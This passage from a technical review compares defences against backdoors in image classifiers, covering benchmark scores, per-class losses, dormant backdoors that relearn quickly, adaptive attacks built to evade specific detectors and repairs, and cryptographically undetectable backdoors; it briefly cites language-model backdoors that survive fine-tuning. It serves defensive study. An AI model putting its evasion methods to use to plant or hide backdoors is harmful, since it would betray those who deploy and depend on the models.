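On ImageNet-1K, both repairs reduced the network's accuracy to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. A network that is almost always wrong can still have a very low ASR, so its ASR means very little. I-BAU was even one of the most consistent defences when Abad and colleagues compared ASRs across datasets.

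Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its published code, and they concede that this probably underestimates several of them. I-BAU is probably one of them. When Song and colleagues stopped it at a favourable point, a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 lost between 0.7 and 4.6 points of accuracy, depending on the attack. The ImageNet results fairly represent what happens when someone runs the published code unchanged, but they don't prove that NAD and I-BAU cannot work on large images.

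Some attacks were weak before any defence, so the ASRs also have to be compared with a baseline. On CIFAR-100, WaNet worked only 34% to 48% of the time. On a ResNet-18, the five attacks averaged 76% before repair, so a drop to 25% is a smaller improvement than it seems. On ImageNet-1K, NARCISSUS and AdvDoor worked less than 2% of the time, and Abad and colleagues left failed attacks like these out of the defence results.

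Metasift was the only method that kept high accuracy and a near-zero ASR on ImageNet-1K. It picks a clean subset out of poisoned data before training, so it cannot help someone who has only the finished model. It also failed badly on CIFAR-100, an easier and much smaller dataset.

### BackdoorBench and its scores

BackdoorBench tries to remove such differences by giving everyone the same code and the same backdoored networks. It first appeared in 2022, and the expanded 2024 version implements 20 attacks and 32 defences. That version reports results for 11,492 attack-defence pairings across four datasets, four architectures and five poisoning rates. The BackdoorBench website offers the networks for download and has a leaderboard with the result of each pairing.

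Besides ASR, clean accuracy and recovered accuracy, the benchmark uses two combined scores. The defence effectiveness rate (DER) is

DER = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

The robust improvement rate (RIR) replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in recovered accuracy:

RIR = [max(0, rise in recovered accuracy) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

Both scores range from 0 to 1, and a repair that changes nothing scores 0.5. The three hypothetical repairs used earlier to explain recovered accuracy show how the scores differ. Repair A gave every input the same answer, B stopped the attack but still misclassified most triggered images, and C classified 84% of triggered images correctly.

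| Repair | DER | RIR |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.96 | 0.91 |

B has a slightly higher DER than C, and only RIR shows how much better C is. A also has a DER above 0.5, although it has ruined the network. Both scores also give a point of clean accuracy the same weight as a point of ASR or recovered accuracy. A user who thinks a backdoor is unlikely would give clean accuracy far more weight.

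At a poisoning rate of 5% on one common architecture, most defences had a high DER against BadNets. Most had a low DER against the blended attack on all four datasets, so this attack, also from 2017, remains a better test than many newer triggers. Scores were much lower on TinyImageNet, the dataset with the most classes.

Recovery also got harder as the number of classes grew. ASR and recovered accuracy would add up to 100% if every triggered image no longer assigned to the target class were assigned to its true class. The shortfall from 100% was smallest on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and grew across traffic signs (43), CIFAR-100 (100) and TinyImageNet (200). With more classes, a network that no longer picks the target class has more ways to be wrong.

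The ranking of the defences changes with the attack, dataset and poisoning rate, so an overall ranking would mean little. ANP and I-BAU did relatively well at all five poisoning rates, except against a few attacks. However, ANP's result makes it look better than it is, because BackdoorBench used the attack success rate to set ANP's threshold.

### What an average hides

DER and RIR depend on overall clean accuracy, which can hide large losses in individual classes. In the CIFAR-100 case that Song and colleagues reported in September 2026, D3 raised the overall accuracy of a network with an input-aware backdoor by 0.72 points, but the worst-hit class lost 24 to 26 points in each of three runs.

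Write A_c for the accuracy on class c, and R_c for its change:

R_c = A_c(after repair) − A_c(before repair)

If w_c is the share of test images that belong to class c, then

change in overall accuracy = Σ w_c·R_c

CIFAR-100 has 100 equally common classes, so each w_c is 0.01. A class that loses 25 points therefore lowers overall accuracy by only 0.25 points, which gains in other classes can offset. For overall accuracy to rise by 0.72 points despite this loss, the other 99 classes needed to gain an average of just under one point each.

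The damage in this case went well beyond one class. The 20 worst-hit classes lost 11.1 points on average, so the other 80 must have gained about 3.7 points on average. Part of that gain probably came from ordinary further training. The network's accuracy started at only 63.6%, compared with 69.7% for the WaNet network, and rose by 5.2 points with Fine-Pruning.

A worst-class figure exaggerates the loss somewhat, because it is the largest of 100 noisy changes. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so a loss of around ten points in some class could well be due to chance. A 25-point loss that recurs in three runs is too large to be explained by chance.

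The same thing happened on German traffic signs, where the classes matter more. Against an input-aware backdoor, I-BAU raised overall accuracy by 0.7 points, but accuracy on the worst-hit kind of sign fell by 25 points on average.

Different repairs also harmed different classes. Song and colleagues listed the fifth of classes that each repair damaged most. For each pair of repairs, they then divided the number of classes on both lists by the number on either. The median was 0.22. For two lists of 20 classes, that means about seven in common, compared with four expected by chance. A defender therefore can't learn from one repair which classes to watch after another repair. Checking each class directly needs clean images that the repair has not used, and with five or ten images per class, even a loss of 25 points would be hard to detect.

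### Where the clean images come from

Most tests of repairs draw the clean set from the network's own training data, which contradicts the usual assumption that the defender has no access to those data. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured what difference the source makes. The study kept the clean set's size at 5% of the training set and compared images the network had trained on, images held back from training, images with altered brightness, images from a generative model, and ImageNet photographs shrunk to CIFAR-10 size.

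The table shows clean accuracy after four repairs of a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor. The ASR was below 4% in every case.

| Clean set | Fine-tuning | FT-SAM | ANP | Neural Polarizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from training | 88.7% | 90.2% | 89.0% | 87.9% |
| Altered brightness | 88.2% | 89.7% | 86.9% | 87.6% |
| Generated | 86.2% | 87.8% | 88.4% | 87.3% |
| Shrunk ImageNet photographs | 76.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% | 84.3% |

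Fine-tuning scored 12 points lower with outside photographs than with held-back images, a larger difference than that between most competing repairs. FT-SAM was the best of the four with held-back images but third with outside photographs, while Neural Polarizer went from last to first. Fine-tuning can change every weight, so it adapts the whole network to whatever images it gets, whereas ANP and Neural Polarizer change much less.

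Images from the training data gave the highest clean accuracy with every repair, but they were not always best at removing the backdoor. Fine-tuning on them worked poorly against the blended attack, and unfamiliar images worked better. Wei, Yang and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images push the weights further from their backdoored values, which is also the idea behind D3. Their explanation is consistent with the finding in BackdoorBench that fine-tuning does little when the network already fits the clean images. For attacks where training images already worked well, however, unfamiliar ones sometimes made the ASR more variable. Tests that use training images may therefore overstate the accuracy a real defender would keep and, for some attacks, understate how well fine-tuning works.

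Wei, Yang and colleagues propose Guided Input Calibration, which slightly changes each clean image before the repair to make the backdoored network more confident of the correct label. With outside photographs, the method raised accuracy after fine-tuning from 76.4% to 85.1%. With generated images on TinyImageNet, it raised accuracy after FT-SAM from 15.4% to 39.6%.

The method could preserve the backdoor, because the easiest way to make the network more confident about an image of the target class may be to add the trigger, and the network is then fine-tuned on the adjusted images. Wei, Yang and colleagues limit the change to each pixel and report that the adjusted images do not resemble poisoned ones. But the limit is 0.1, or about 25 steps out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. That is enough to add a chessboard trigger, which needs only 2 or 3 steps, and none of the seven attacks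 they test uses one.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Every repair should start from the same backdoored networks and use the same number of clean images from the same source. Song and colleagues do this by training one network for each combination of dataset, architecture and attack, and giving all repairs the same clean subset in each of three runs. One network per combination is still few, because results for the chessboard attack varied a lot between networks that differed only in their training run. A comparison should also report the ASR before repair and cover several poisoning rates, since a repair that does well at 10% may do worse at 5%.

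Tuning is harder to equalise. Abad and colleagues recommend either default settings for every defence or the same tuning effort for each. The ASR on the test attack should not guide the choice of settings in either case. Song and colleagues deliberately break this rule because they were studying what accuracy does not show, rather than which repair is best. One solution is to tune every repair on a few known attacks, freeze the settings and test on different attacks.

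Defences also need to be compared using the same measurements. Attack success rate (ASR) and overall accuracy are not enough. A comparison also needs recovered accuracy, accuracy on the worst-hit classes, the accuracy lost when a defence is applied to a network with no backdoor, and the spread over repeated runs. Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets test ten times and found that the ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences, so a single run can rank two defences wrongly.

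No test of this kind has included clipping yet. Abad and colleagues, BackdoorBench, and Song and colleagues all left it out. The evidence that clipping beats pruning and fine-tuning still comes mainly from the UNIT and MMAC papers, which contradict each other on how well the competing defences work.

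## Is the backdoor gone once the attack fails?

A repair can bring the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero without removing the backdoor. The model may still contain most of what it learned about the trigger, in which case a small change to its weights could make the backdoor work again. A model that never had a backdoor would have to learn one from scratch.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, offer a formal definition of complete removal. Let f_clean be the model that training would have produced without the attack. Removal is complete if, on both the clean and the triggered data,

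f_repaired(x) = f_clean(x)

This is stricter than a low ASR, but it covers only outputs. Two networks can agree on all these inputs and still have very different weights, and one may relearn the backdoor much faster than the other. Researchers have to retrain the model or examine its activations to find that out.

### Retraining on a few poisoned images

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly repaired models relearn a backdoor. They trained each repaired CIFAR-10 model for five more passes over 1,000 images, one to ten of which were poisoned. These tests covered three networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161) and four attacks: BadNets, a blended trigger, the clean-label attack, and SSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image. They also tested ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 and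 TinyImageNet with 10 to 35 poisoned images, but omitted the clean-label attack because it did not reliably plant a backdoor on those datasets.

The two controls were a clean model and a backdoored model repaired by fine-tuning on real images that carried the true trigger and had correct labels. No ordinary defender can do this, but it shows what a thorough repair might achieve.

The backdoor's average attack success rate (ASR) returned to about 82% after ANP, which prunes fragile units, and 85% after FST, which shifts the classifier's weights. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a 5% poisoning rate. The BTI-DBF repair reconstructs a trigger and trains the network to ignore it.

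| Repair | Average ASR before retraining | BadNets, after | Blended, after | SSBA, after | Clean-label, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 1.5% | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
| FST | 0.7% | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% |
| True trigger | 1.3% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
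| Clean model | 0.7% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

For the blended attack, only one of the 1,000 images was poisoned, yet it brought the ASR back to 99.9% after FST, while the clean model reached only 8.1%. The comparison with the clean model is essential because enough poisoned images will plant a backdoor in any network, which is why Min and colleagues kept the number low. They report that ten BadNets images would have raised the clean model's ASR significantly.

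The backdoor did not always return. On a ResNet-50 repaired with I-BAU, retraining raised the BadNets attack success rate to only 17.9%. With a 1% poisoning rate, the blended backdoor's success rate stayed below 1% after ANP. But each of the five repairs failed against at least one attack.

### Too close to the backdoored weights

To find out why, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored model, W₀, with those of the repaired one, W₁:

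W(t) = (1 − t)·W₀ + t·W₁

Mixing the weights of the backdoored model (t = 0) and the repaired one (t = 1) gives a series of models in between, which the paper calls the backdoor-connected path. With the ordinary repairs, the attack success rate (ASR) climbed above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mix. With the true-trigger repair, the ASR was still at most 2% at the halfway point and stayed low until the backdoored share passed 80%.

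They also mixed ordinary repaired models with the one repaired using the true trigger, and no mix brought the backdoor back. So both kinds of repair reach the same region of low ASR, but ordinary repairs stop near its edge, where a little retraining can push the model out again.

This explanation is plausible but unproven, since retraining need not follow the straight line between two sets of weights. FST also shows that moving some weights away from their backdoored values is not enough. D3 maximises the distance of the linear layers' weights from their starting point, so it would be an obvious repair to test, but neither Min and colleagues nor Zhu, Wei and colleagues include it.

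### Path-Aware Minimization

The remedy that Min and colleagues propose, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), keeps pushing the weights along this path after the ASR has fallen. Let W be the current weights. Each step computes

d = W₀ − W

W̃ = W + ρ·d/‖d‖

W ← W − η·∇L(W̃)

The first two lines find a point W̃ that lies a distance ρ back towards the backdoored model. The third computes the gradient of the loss L at that point and applies it to W, with learning rate η. For a single weight that started at 0 and has reached 2, a ρ of 0.5 means computing the gradient at 1.5 and applying it at 2. The backdoor works better at W̃ than at W, so the gradient there still provides a correction even when W already looks safe. L is computed on clean images and on images with a trigger that BTI-DBF reconstructed, all with their true labels.

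After the same retraining as before, the average ASR with PAM was 4.6% for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 1.0% on CIFAR-100 and 7.5% on TinyImageNet. PAM substantially reduced clean accuracy, from 94.6% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 68.2% on TinyImageNet. FT-SAM also computes gradients at shifted weights, but it shifts them in the direction that raises the loss most. When Min and colleagues gave FT-SAM the same reconstructed triggers, retraining brought the ASR of all four backdoors on CIFAR-10 back to at least 92%, so the direction of the shift seems to matter.

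Its size, ρ, also matters. Against the blended attack, the attack success rate after retraining was 33.3% with a ρ of 0.1, 2.7% with 0.5 and 0.3% with 0.9, while clean accuracy after the repair fell from 94.0% to 92.0% over that range. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues used 0.5 for two of the attacks and 0.9 for the other two, but a defender who does not know the attack cannot choose ρ this way. They suggest choosing ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a set limit.

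Zhu, Wei and colleagues later retested PAM against ten attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, and it did much worse. They compared it with their own method, BI-BAU. It searches for altered images that the backdoored model assigns to the target class but that keep their original content, and trains the model to classify them correctly. It also protects the weights that matter most for clean images. The averages over the ten attacks were:

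| Repair | ASR before retraining | ASR after retraining | Clean accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTI-DBF | 25.5% | 68.3% | 85.9% |
| ANP | 17.1% | 51.4% | 86.3% |
| PAM | 12.9% | 45.2% | 83.1% |
| BI-BAU | 3.9% | 12.5% | 84.2% |
| True trigger | 0.4% | 10.0% | 87.4% |

Even on BadNets, PAM's ASR after retraining was 58.1%, compared with 3.9% in the original tests. According to the retest, PAM does poorly against harder attacks because it depends on BTI-DBF, which reconstructs triggers poorly when their features overlap with ordinary ones. BI-BAU comes close to the true-trigger repair, but it lowers clean accuracy by about six points from the backdoored models' average of 90.3%.

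The true-trigger repair failed on one attack. After retraining, Refool, whose trigger imitates a reflection in glass, worked 70.8% of the time, compared with an average of 3.3% for the other nine attacks. The comparison did not include a clean model, so it does not show whether the Refool backdoor had survived or whether any network would learn that trigger quickly.

### Dormant backdoors

A second line of evidence comes from the activations of repaired models. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, first identify the units that react most to the trigger in the backdoored model. For each layer, they then measure how similar these units' activations on triggered images are in two models. Let S_r be the similarity between the repaired and the backdoored model, and S_c the similarity between a clean and the backdoored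 model. Their backdoor existence coefficient is the average over all layers of

(S_r − S_c) / (1 − S_c)

A clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1. A layer with S_r of 0.8 and S_c of 0.3 scores 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. Calculating the coefficient requires the trigger and a clean model, so researchers can use it in experiments but a defender cannot.

Zhu, Liang and Wu measured the coefficient for six repairs and seven attacks. It often stayed high even when the ASR was close to zero, and they conclude that the backdoors were dormant. The coefficient was relatively low for I-BAU and FT-SAM but notably high for FST, even though FST's average ASR was only 2.4%. They suggest that FST mainly disrupts the backdoor by resetting the final classifier, which would leave the earlier layers' response to the trigger largely intact. This explanation fits how quickly FST models relearned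 their backdoors.

They also made dormant backdoors work again without changing the repaired models. With full knowledge of the model, they succeeded 79.3% of the time on average over four combinations of dataset and network. But the same technique made clean models predict the target class 61.7% of the time. Clean models have no backdoor to reactivate, so only the difference of 17.6 points is evidence of something left behind. This difference ranged from about 9 points for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to 31 points on TinyImageNet.

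High similarity does not always mean fast relearning. For BadNets models, Zhu, Wei and colleagues calculated a rescaled coefficient of 0.62 after ANP and 0.16 after BTI-DBF, which suggests that ANP had left much more of the backdoor. Yet their retraining test restored the backdoor to only 3.6% after ANP, compared with 88.6% after BTI-DBF. Min and colleagues had found 100% for ANP on the same attack, so retraining results also differ between laboratories.

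### Backdoors and later fine-tuning

The retraining test adds poisoned images on purpose, whereas most people who adapt a downloaded model use clean data. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 examine backdoors under this kind of ordinary reuse:

- *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tests whether backdoors in language models outlast clean fine-tuning on the original task, followed by training on programming and mathematics.
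- In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a language-model backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task, sorting news articles.
- *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports that a backdoored search component still performed much worse on triggered queries than on clean ones after pruning and up to 30 passes of clean fine-tuning.
- Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, found that ordinary backdoors vanish when a new model learns from a backdoored one on clean images, but that a backdoor built on patterns common in those images survives.
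- Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, describe a backdoor in image encoders that stays dormant until the user fine-tunes the encoder on clean data.

In the last of these, a user who tests the encoder on receipt will find a low ASR, but the user's own fine-tuning then activates the backdoor. Testing again after fine-tuning would help only if the user could detect the backdoor without the trigger.

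Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, look for the backdoor in the weights of models that describe images or answer questions about them. They compare the changes that poisoned and clean fine-tuning make to the weights, and find a few directions that appear only in the poisoned version. Four earlier repairs, including ANP and Fine-Pruning, left at least 93% of the change along these directions, by a measure based on squared size. Their repair, which removes the directions, leaves at most 17%. It needs the weights from before the fine-tuning, which are public for many such models but not for a classifier that the vendor trained from scratch.

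### How durable is clipping?

Activation clipping alters no weights, as Wang, Xiang and colleagues note, so the whole backdoor remains in the network and the protection lasts only while the bounds are in place. The bounds are easy to lose because they are an addition to the network's architecture. Anyone who copies only the weights into a standard ResNet-18 gets the original backdoored model.

It is less clear what happens if someone fine-tunes a clipped model and keeps the bounds, and nobody appears to have published a test of this. Min and colleagues and both later studies of repaired models leave clipping out. The nearest evidence comes from *PAD-FT* and MM-BM combined with Fine-Pruning, where further training after clipping did not restore the backdoor. But in both cases the training was part of the repair and used clean or mostly clean images.

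There is reason to expect some resistance because, as Wang, Miller and Kesidis point out, clipping widens the range of inputs over which a unit's derivative is zero. An image whose trigger drives a unit above its bound therefore produces no gradient for the weights leading into that unit, so training on the image cannot adjust them.

The weights leading out of the unit can still change. In the earlier invented example, after one unit was clipped at 2, the target class scored 1.8, against 4.5 for the true class. If later training on poisoned images raised the unit's outgoing weight from 0.8 to 2.2, the target would score 4.6 and the attack would succeed, even though the unit's activation never exceeded 2. On a clean image, where the activation is 1, the target would score 2.4 and the true class would still win.

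Clean fine-tuning changes the normal range of activations, so the old clipping bounds may become too loose to stop the trigger or so tight that they reduce accuracy. A defender who fine-tunes a clipped model should therefore refit the bounds afterwards.

### When it is enough that the trigger fails

For some defenders, a dormant backdoor may not matter much. Suppose a carmaker repairs a sign classifier, installs it in its cars and never retrains it. The attacker can put stickers on signs but can't change the weights, so it makes little difference how fast the model would relearn the backdoor. Min and colleagues concede that their retraining test assumes access to the weights, which real attackers usually don't have.

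They therefore also tested an attacker who can only send inputs to the repaired model and read its outputs. The ASR rose by 66 points on average, while clean models were hardly affected. However, the first version of this attack also fooled clean models, and they adjusted it to prevent that, so the contrast is partly a result of the design. Zhu, Liang and Wu did not make this adjustment, and their query-only attack succeeded 53.4% of the time on repaired models and 41.4% on clean ones. By that estimate, the dormant backdoor adds 12 points to the success rate the attack already has on a clean model.

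A defender who keeps control of the model can reasonably weigh that extra risk against the accuracy that would be lost in a more thorough repair. A company that publishes the repaired weights or lets customers fine-tune them is in a different position, because it can't control what data others will use or whether they will keep the clipping bounds.

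## Are there backdoors that no such defence can catch?

A backdoor can escape detection because current methods have gaps, because its maker designed it to evade a particular defence, or because finding it would require breaking cryptography. Only a proof can establish that no defence can catch a backdoor, since experiments can only show that the defences tested missed it.

### Gaps in today's methods

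Most of the failures described so far are gaps in individual defences that other defences can cover. For example, the chessboard trigger often survives clipping, but NAD and I-BAU usually disable it and MM-BD usually detects it.

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Koffas and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve existing attacks against a range of defences, including nine repairs that prune or fine-tune the model. On CIFAR-10, every attack failed against at least one repair. FT-SAM alone cut the success rate of all twelve attacks to 24% or less.

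The results were worse on photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. After repair with FT-SAM, AdvDoor still succeeded 98.9% of the time and NARCISSUS 83.4%. The other two repairs in that test, I-BAU and Channel Lipschitz pruning, also left both attacks working more than half the time. A better repair might still stop them, so the failure of current methods does not prove that no defence can.

### Attackers who know the defence

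An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the backdoor to survive it. The MM-BD, MMAC and UNIT papers each test their own method against such attackers.

The attacker in the MM-BD test controls training and penalises large margins for the target class. Wang, Xiang and colleagues found that a strong enough penalty hid the backdoor from the detector but lowered the attack success rate and, to a lesser extent, clean accuracy. A stronger attacker also raises the margins of the other classes. The resulting model kept an attack success rate of 96.0% and a clean accuracy of 88.8%, and MM-BD missed the backdoor because the p-value of 0.34 was above the 0.05 detection threshold.

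Wang, Xiang and colleagues emphasise how much computing time the adaptive attacks take. Normal training took 35 minutes for 60 passes over the data, while a single pass took 62 minutes for the basic adaptive attack and 642 for the stronger one. But one pass could be enough to hide the basic backdoor, and an extra hour will not deter a serious attacker. Even 642 minutes is less than half a day. The loss of accuracy is also easy to miss, because the buyer has no clean model to compare with. The Checkerboard attack, which uses clean-label poisoning, also escaped MM-BD.

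MM-BM still cut the average attack success rate of the basic adaptive attacks to 2.3%, while clean accuracy was 85.8%. The attacker had reduced the target's margin but had not tried to reduce the activations that clipping limits. There is no corresponding result for the stronger attack.

The attacker in the MMAC test does target activations, and has the defender's clean images. Training alternates between estimating the clipping bounds and penalising triggered images whose activations exceed them. Wang, Xiang and colleagues varied the weight of this penalty, β, on a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets patch. Without a defence, the backdoor worked 100% of the time at every value they tried.

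| β | Clean accuracy, no defence | ASR after MMAC | ASR after MMDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90.0% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 88.7% | 15.8% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 82.3% | 39.4% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 77.8% | 53.1% | 2.3% |

To beat MMAC about half the time, the attacker had to accept a clean accuracy of 77.8%, compared with 91.6% for ordinary BadNets models. A buyer might well reject a model with the lower accuracy.

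However, an attacker who knows MMAC could more easily use the one-to-one chessboard backdoor, which survives MMAC more than half the time without adaptation. Models with this backdoor had a normal clean accuracy of 91.2%. The adaptive test starts from a trigger that clipping handles well, so it makes MMAC look more robust than it is. It is also a weak test of MMDF, because the attacker never tries to hide the change in margin that MMDF measures.

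Cheng and colleagues tested UNIT against three adaptive attacks, again with BadNets-style triggers. In one, the attacker trains the network to give similar activations for clean and triggered images. At the strongest setting, the measured difference between the two sets of activations fell from 0.111 to 0.0015 and clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points, but UNIT still reduced the attack success rate to 0.9%. Cheng and colleagues say this is because UNIT can clip even a slight excess in activation.

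The other two attackers make the backdoor more selective. In one test it works only on a single source class, and in the other it ignores noisy copies of the trigger. Both restrictions are meant to make the backdoor depend more on units that also process ordinary features. UNIT reduced the attack success rate to at most 4.4% in the first test and about 1% in the second. None of these attackers trains against UNIT's bounds in the way the attacker in the MMAC test trains against MMAC's, so UNIT has not been tested against the most direct adaptive attack.

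### Backdoors that leave little trace in the weights

Xu, Koffas and colleagues designed an attack, Grond, to resist many defences at once. They first measured how much each unit's output changes when the trigger appears. In networks with older backdoors, the outputs of a few units changed far more than the rest. For the ten attacks they examined this way, deleting those units disabled the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high. An ordinary defender cannot make this measurement because it requires the trigger.

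The Grond attack spreads its backdoor over many units. The attacker controls training and repeatedly suppresses the most sensitive units, so that no small group is responsible for the backdoor. The trigger is a faint additive pattern that imitates features of the target class. Deleting the units that respond most to the trigger also damages ordinary classification.

The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent. Attacks that poison data use a 5% poisoning rate. The DFBA attack edits weights directly. RNP makes the network unlearn and relearn its task to expose suspicious units, then prunes them.

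| Repair | BadNets | NARCISSUS | DFBA | Grond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99.6 | 100 | 98.0 |
| Fine-Pruning | 71.7 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 99.7 |
| ANP | 1.1 | 49.2 | 9.6 | 94.0 |
| Channel Lipschitz pruning | 49.0 | 97.8 | 9.6 | 87.9 |
| RNP | 13.8 | 94.6 | 0.9 | 85.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 44.0 | 92.9 | 10.1 | 94.3 |
| FT-SAM | 2.8 | 24.0 | 5.2 | 80.1 |
| I-BAU | 76.0 | 51.7 | 100 | 93.9 |
| FST | 13.1 | 54.2 | 57.6 | 99.9 |
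| BTI-DBF | 13.1 | 98.1 | 100 | 99.0 |

Grond worked at least 80% of the time after every repair. Its clean accuracy before repair was 93.4%, similar to that of the older attacks, so its main drawback for the attacker was that it required more than poisoning data. Five detectors did no better than the repairs. Neural Cleanse and a related method each caught 5 of 20 models at this poisoning rate, BTI-DBF caught 3, and UNICORN and FeatureRE caught none. UNICORN tended to report every class as a target, even in models without a backdoor, so its zero does not mean that it judged the models clean.

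A weakness that clean networks share is unlikely to fully explain why Grond's trigger works, even though universal adversarial changes also work without a planted backdoor. On another architecture, InceptionNeXt, the same kind of trigger worked 92.0% of the time after FT-SAM if the attacker had spread the backdoor, but only 2.4% of the time if the attacker had not.

Xu, Koffas and colleagues did not test MM-BD, MMAC or UNIT against Grond. Grond's trigger is faint and acts through many units, like the chessboard, so clipping may well work poorly against it. MM-BD might do better, although its results on clean-label attacks are mixed.

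### Backdoors that training did not insert

An attacker who edits the weights of a finished model does not need the repetition that the overfitting account relies on, and can choose how strongly the model responds to the trigger. The response must be strong enough to override the true class, but it need not be excessive. The attacker could also raise a unit's outgoing weight, which clipping does not limit.

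DFBA edits a few weights to create a path through the network, using one unit in each layer before the output. The four pruning methods left an attack success rate of at most 9.6%, probably because such a narrow path is easy to cut. FT-SAM also worked, but I-BAU and BTI-DBF both left the backdoor working 100% of the time, apparently because neither found a substitute trigger that activated the path. So a repair that works on poisoned models may fail completely on an edited one. Conversely, Fine-Pruning removed DFBA but left BadNets working 71.7% of the time.

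A backdoor can also be part of the architecture, such as a fixed operation that an attacker adds to recognise the trigger and override the network's output. Fine-tuning the weights would not remove this operation, and clipping or pruning the ordinary units might not affect it. If the model is supposed to be a standard ResNet-18, the defender can get rid of any added operation by copying the weights into a newly built ResNet-18. This doesn't work if the architecture is new and the defender cannot tell which parts belong there.

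Quantisation rounds a model's weights to fewer possible values to save memory. An attacker can try to choose weights that make the model behave normally at full precision but give it a working backdoor after rounding. The backdoor would then not yet work in the full-precision model, so a defender should run detection and repair on the quantised model and fit any clipping bounds to its activations.

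The MM-BD, MMAC and UNIT papers test none of these three routes. Xu, Koffas and colleagues include DFBA, but not architectural or quantisation backdoors. The expectations above for those two are based on how the defences work, not on experiments.

### When detection is impossible

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. In the paper's hypothetical example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any rejected application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount.

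Their first construction works with any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The backdoored model checks whether part of each input is a valid signature. If it is, the backdoor determines the output. Otherwise, the model behaves like the original classifier.

The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If they do, nobody without the key can efficiently find any input on which the original and backdoored models disagree, even after reading the backdoored model's weights. Trigger inversion therefore cannot find the planted trigger, and MM-BD's search for large margins would not reach a triggered input either.

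The theorem does not guarantee that the signature check stays hidden from someone who inspects the network, and it does not rule out clipping or pruning as defences. A defender who recognises the part of the network that checks signatures could delete it.

In a separate theorem about fine-tuning, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to add so much redundancy to any network that changing a single weight has no effect on its outputs. The gradient is then zero for every loss, so gradient descent leaves the network unchanged, including any backdoor. But the owner would soon notice that the network cannot learn anything new. The theorem also does not cover pruning, which deletes many weights at once without following a gradient.

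### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

The second construction remains undetectable even to someone who can read all the weights and the training data, but it applies only to particular networks. One is a network with a single hidden layer of random features, which classifies an input x by the sign of

Σ w_i·cos(2π(g_i·x + b_i))

Training chooses the output weights w_i, while the hidden weights g_i and offsets b_i come from a random number generator and stay fixed. The attacker follows the training procedure but tampers with the generator so that adding a secret pattern to any input shifts every cosine by half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos(θ), every feature changes sign, and so does their weighted sum.

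If a clean input scores +3, the triggered input scores −3. The trigger shifts the score by 6, twice the original margin. This is the minimum shift in the 2τ derivation when the two margins are equal, so there is no excess margin to detect.

Telling the tampered random numbers from genuine ones would require solving lattice problems, which many cryptographers expect to remain hard even for quantum computers. If these problems are hard, no efficient detector can reliably tell the backdoored network from a clean one.

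This theorem rules out detection but does not rule out repair. The formula shows why the backdoor would still be hard to remove with common repairs. Clipping has no unusually large activations to cap, because the trigger only reverses their signs. Pruning some hidden units leaves others whose signs still flip. Retraining the output weights changes each w_i but does not stop the features from flipping. A repair would have to change the hidden weights to break the mechanism. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor can survive gradient descent on the whole network.

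They describe a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLUs, which relies on the assumption that a different statistical problem is hard. The trigger makes the inputs to the ReLUs vary more, which can raise the output. Clipping might therefore weaken a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, though nobody has proved that it would.

Neither construction applies to a deep image classifier whose layers have all been trained. With the random-feature backdoor, anyone who sees one triggered input and its original can work out the secret pattern and use it on any other input. The signature backdoor does not have this weakness, but it is visible in the network's structure. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether a natural training procedure allows a backdoor that avoids both problems.

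### Removing what nobody can detect

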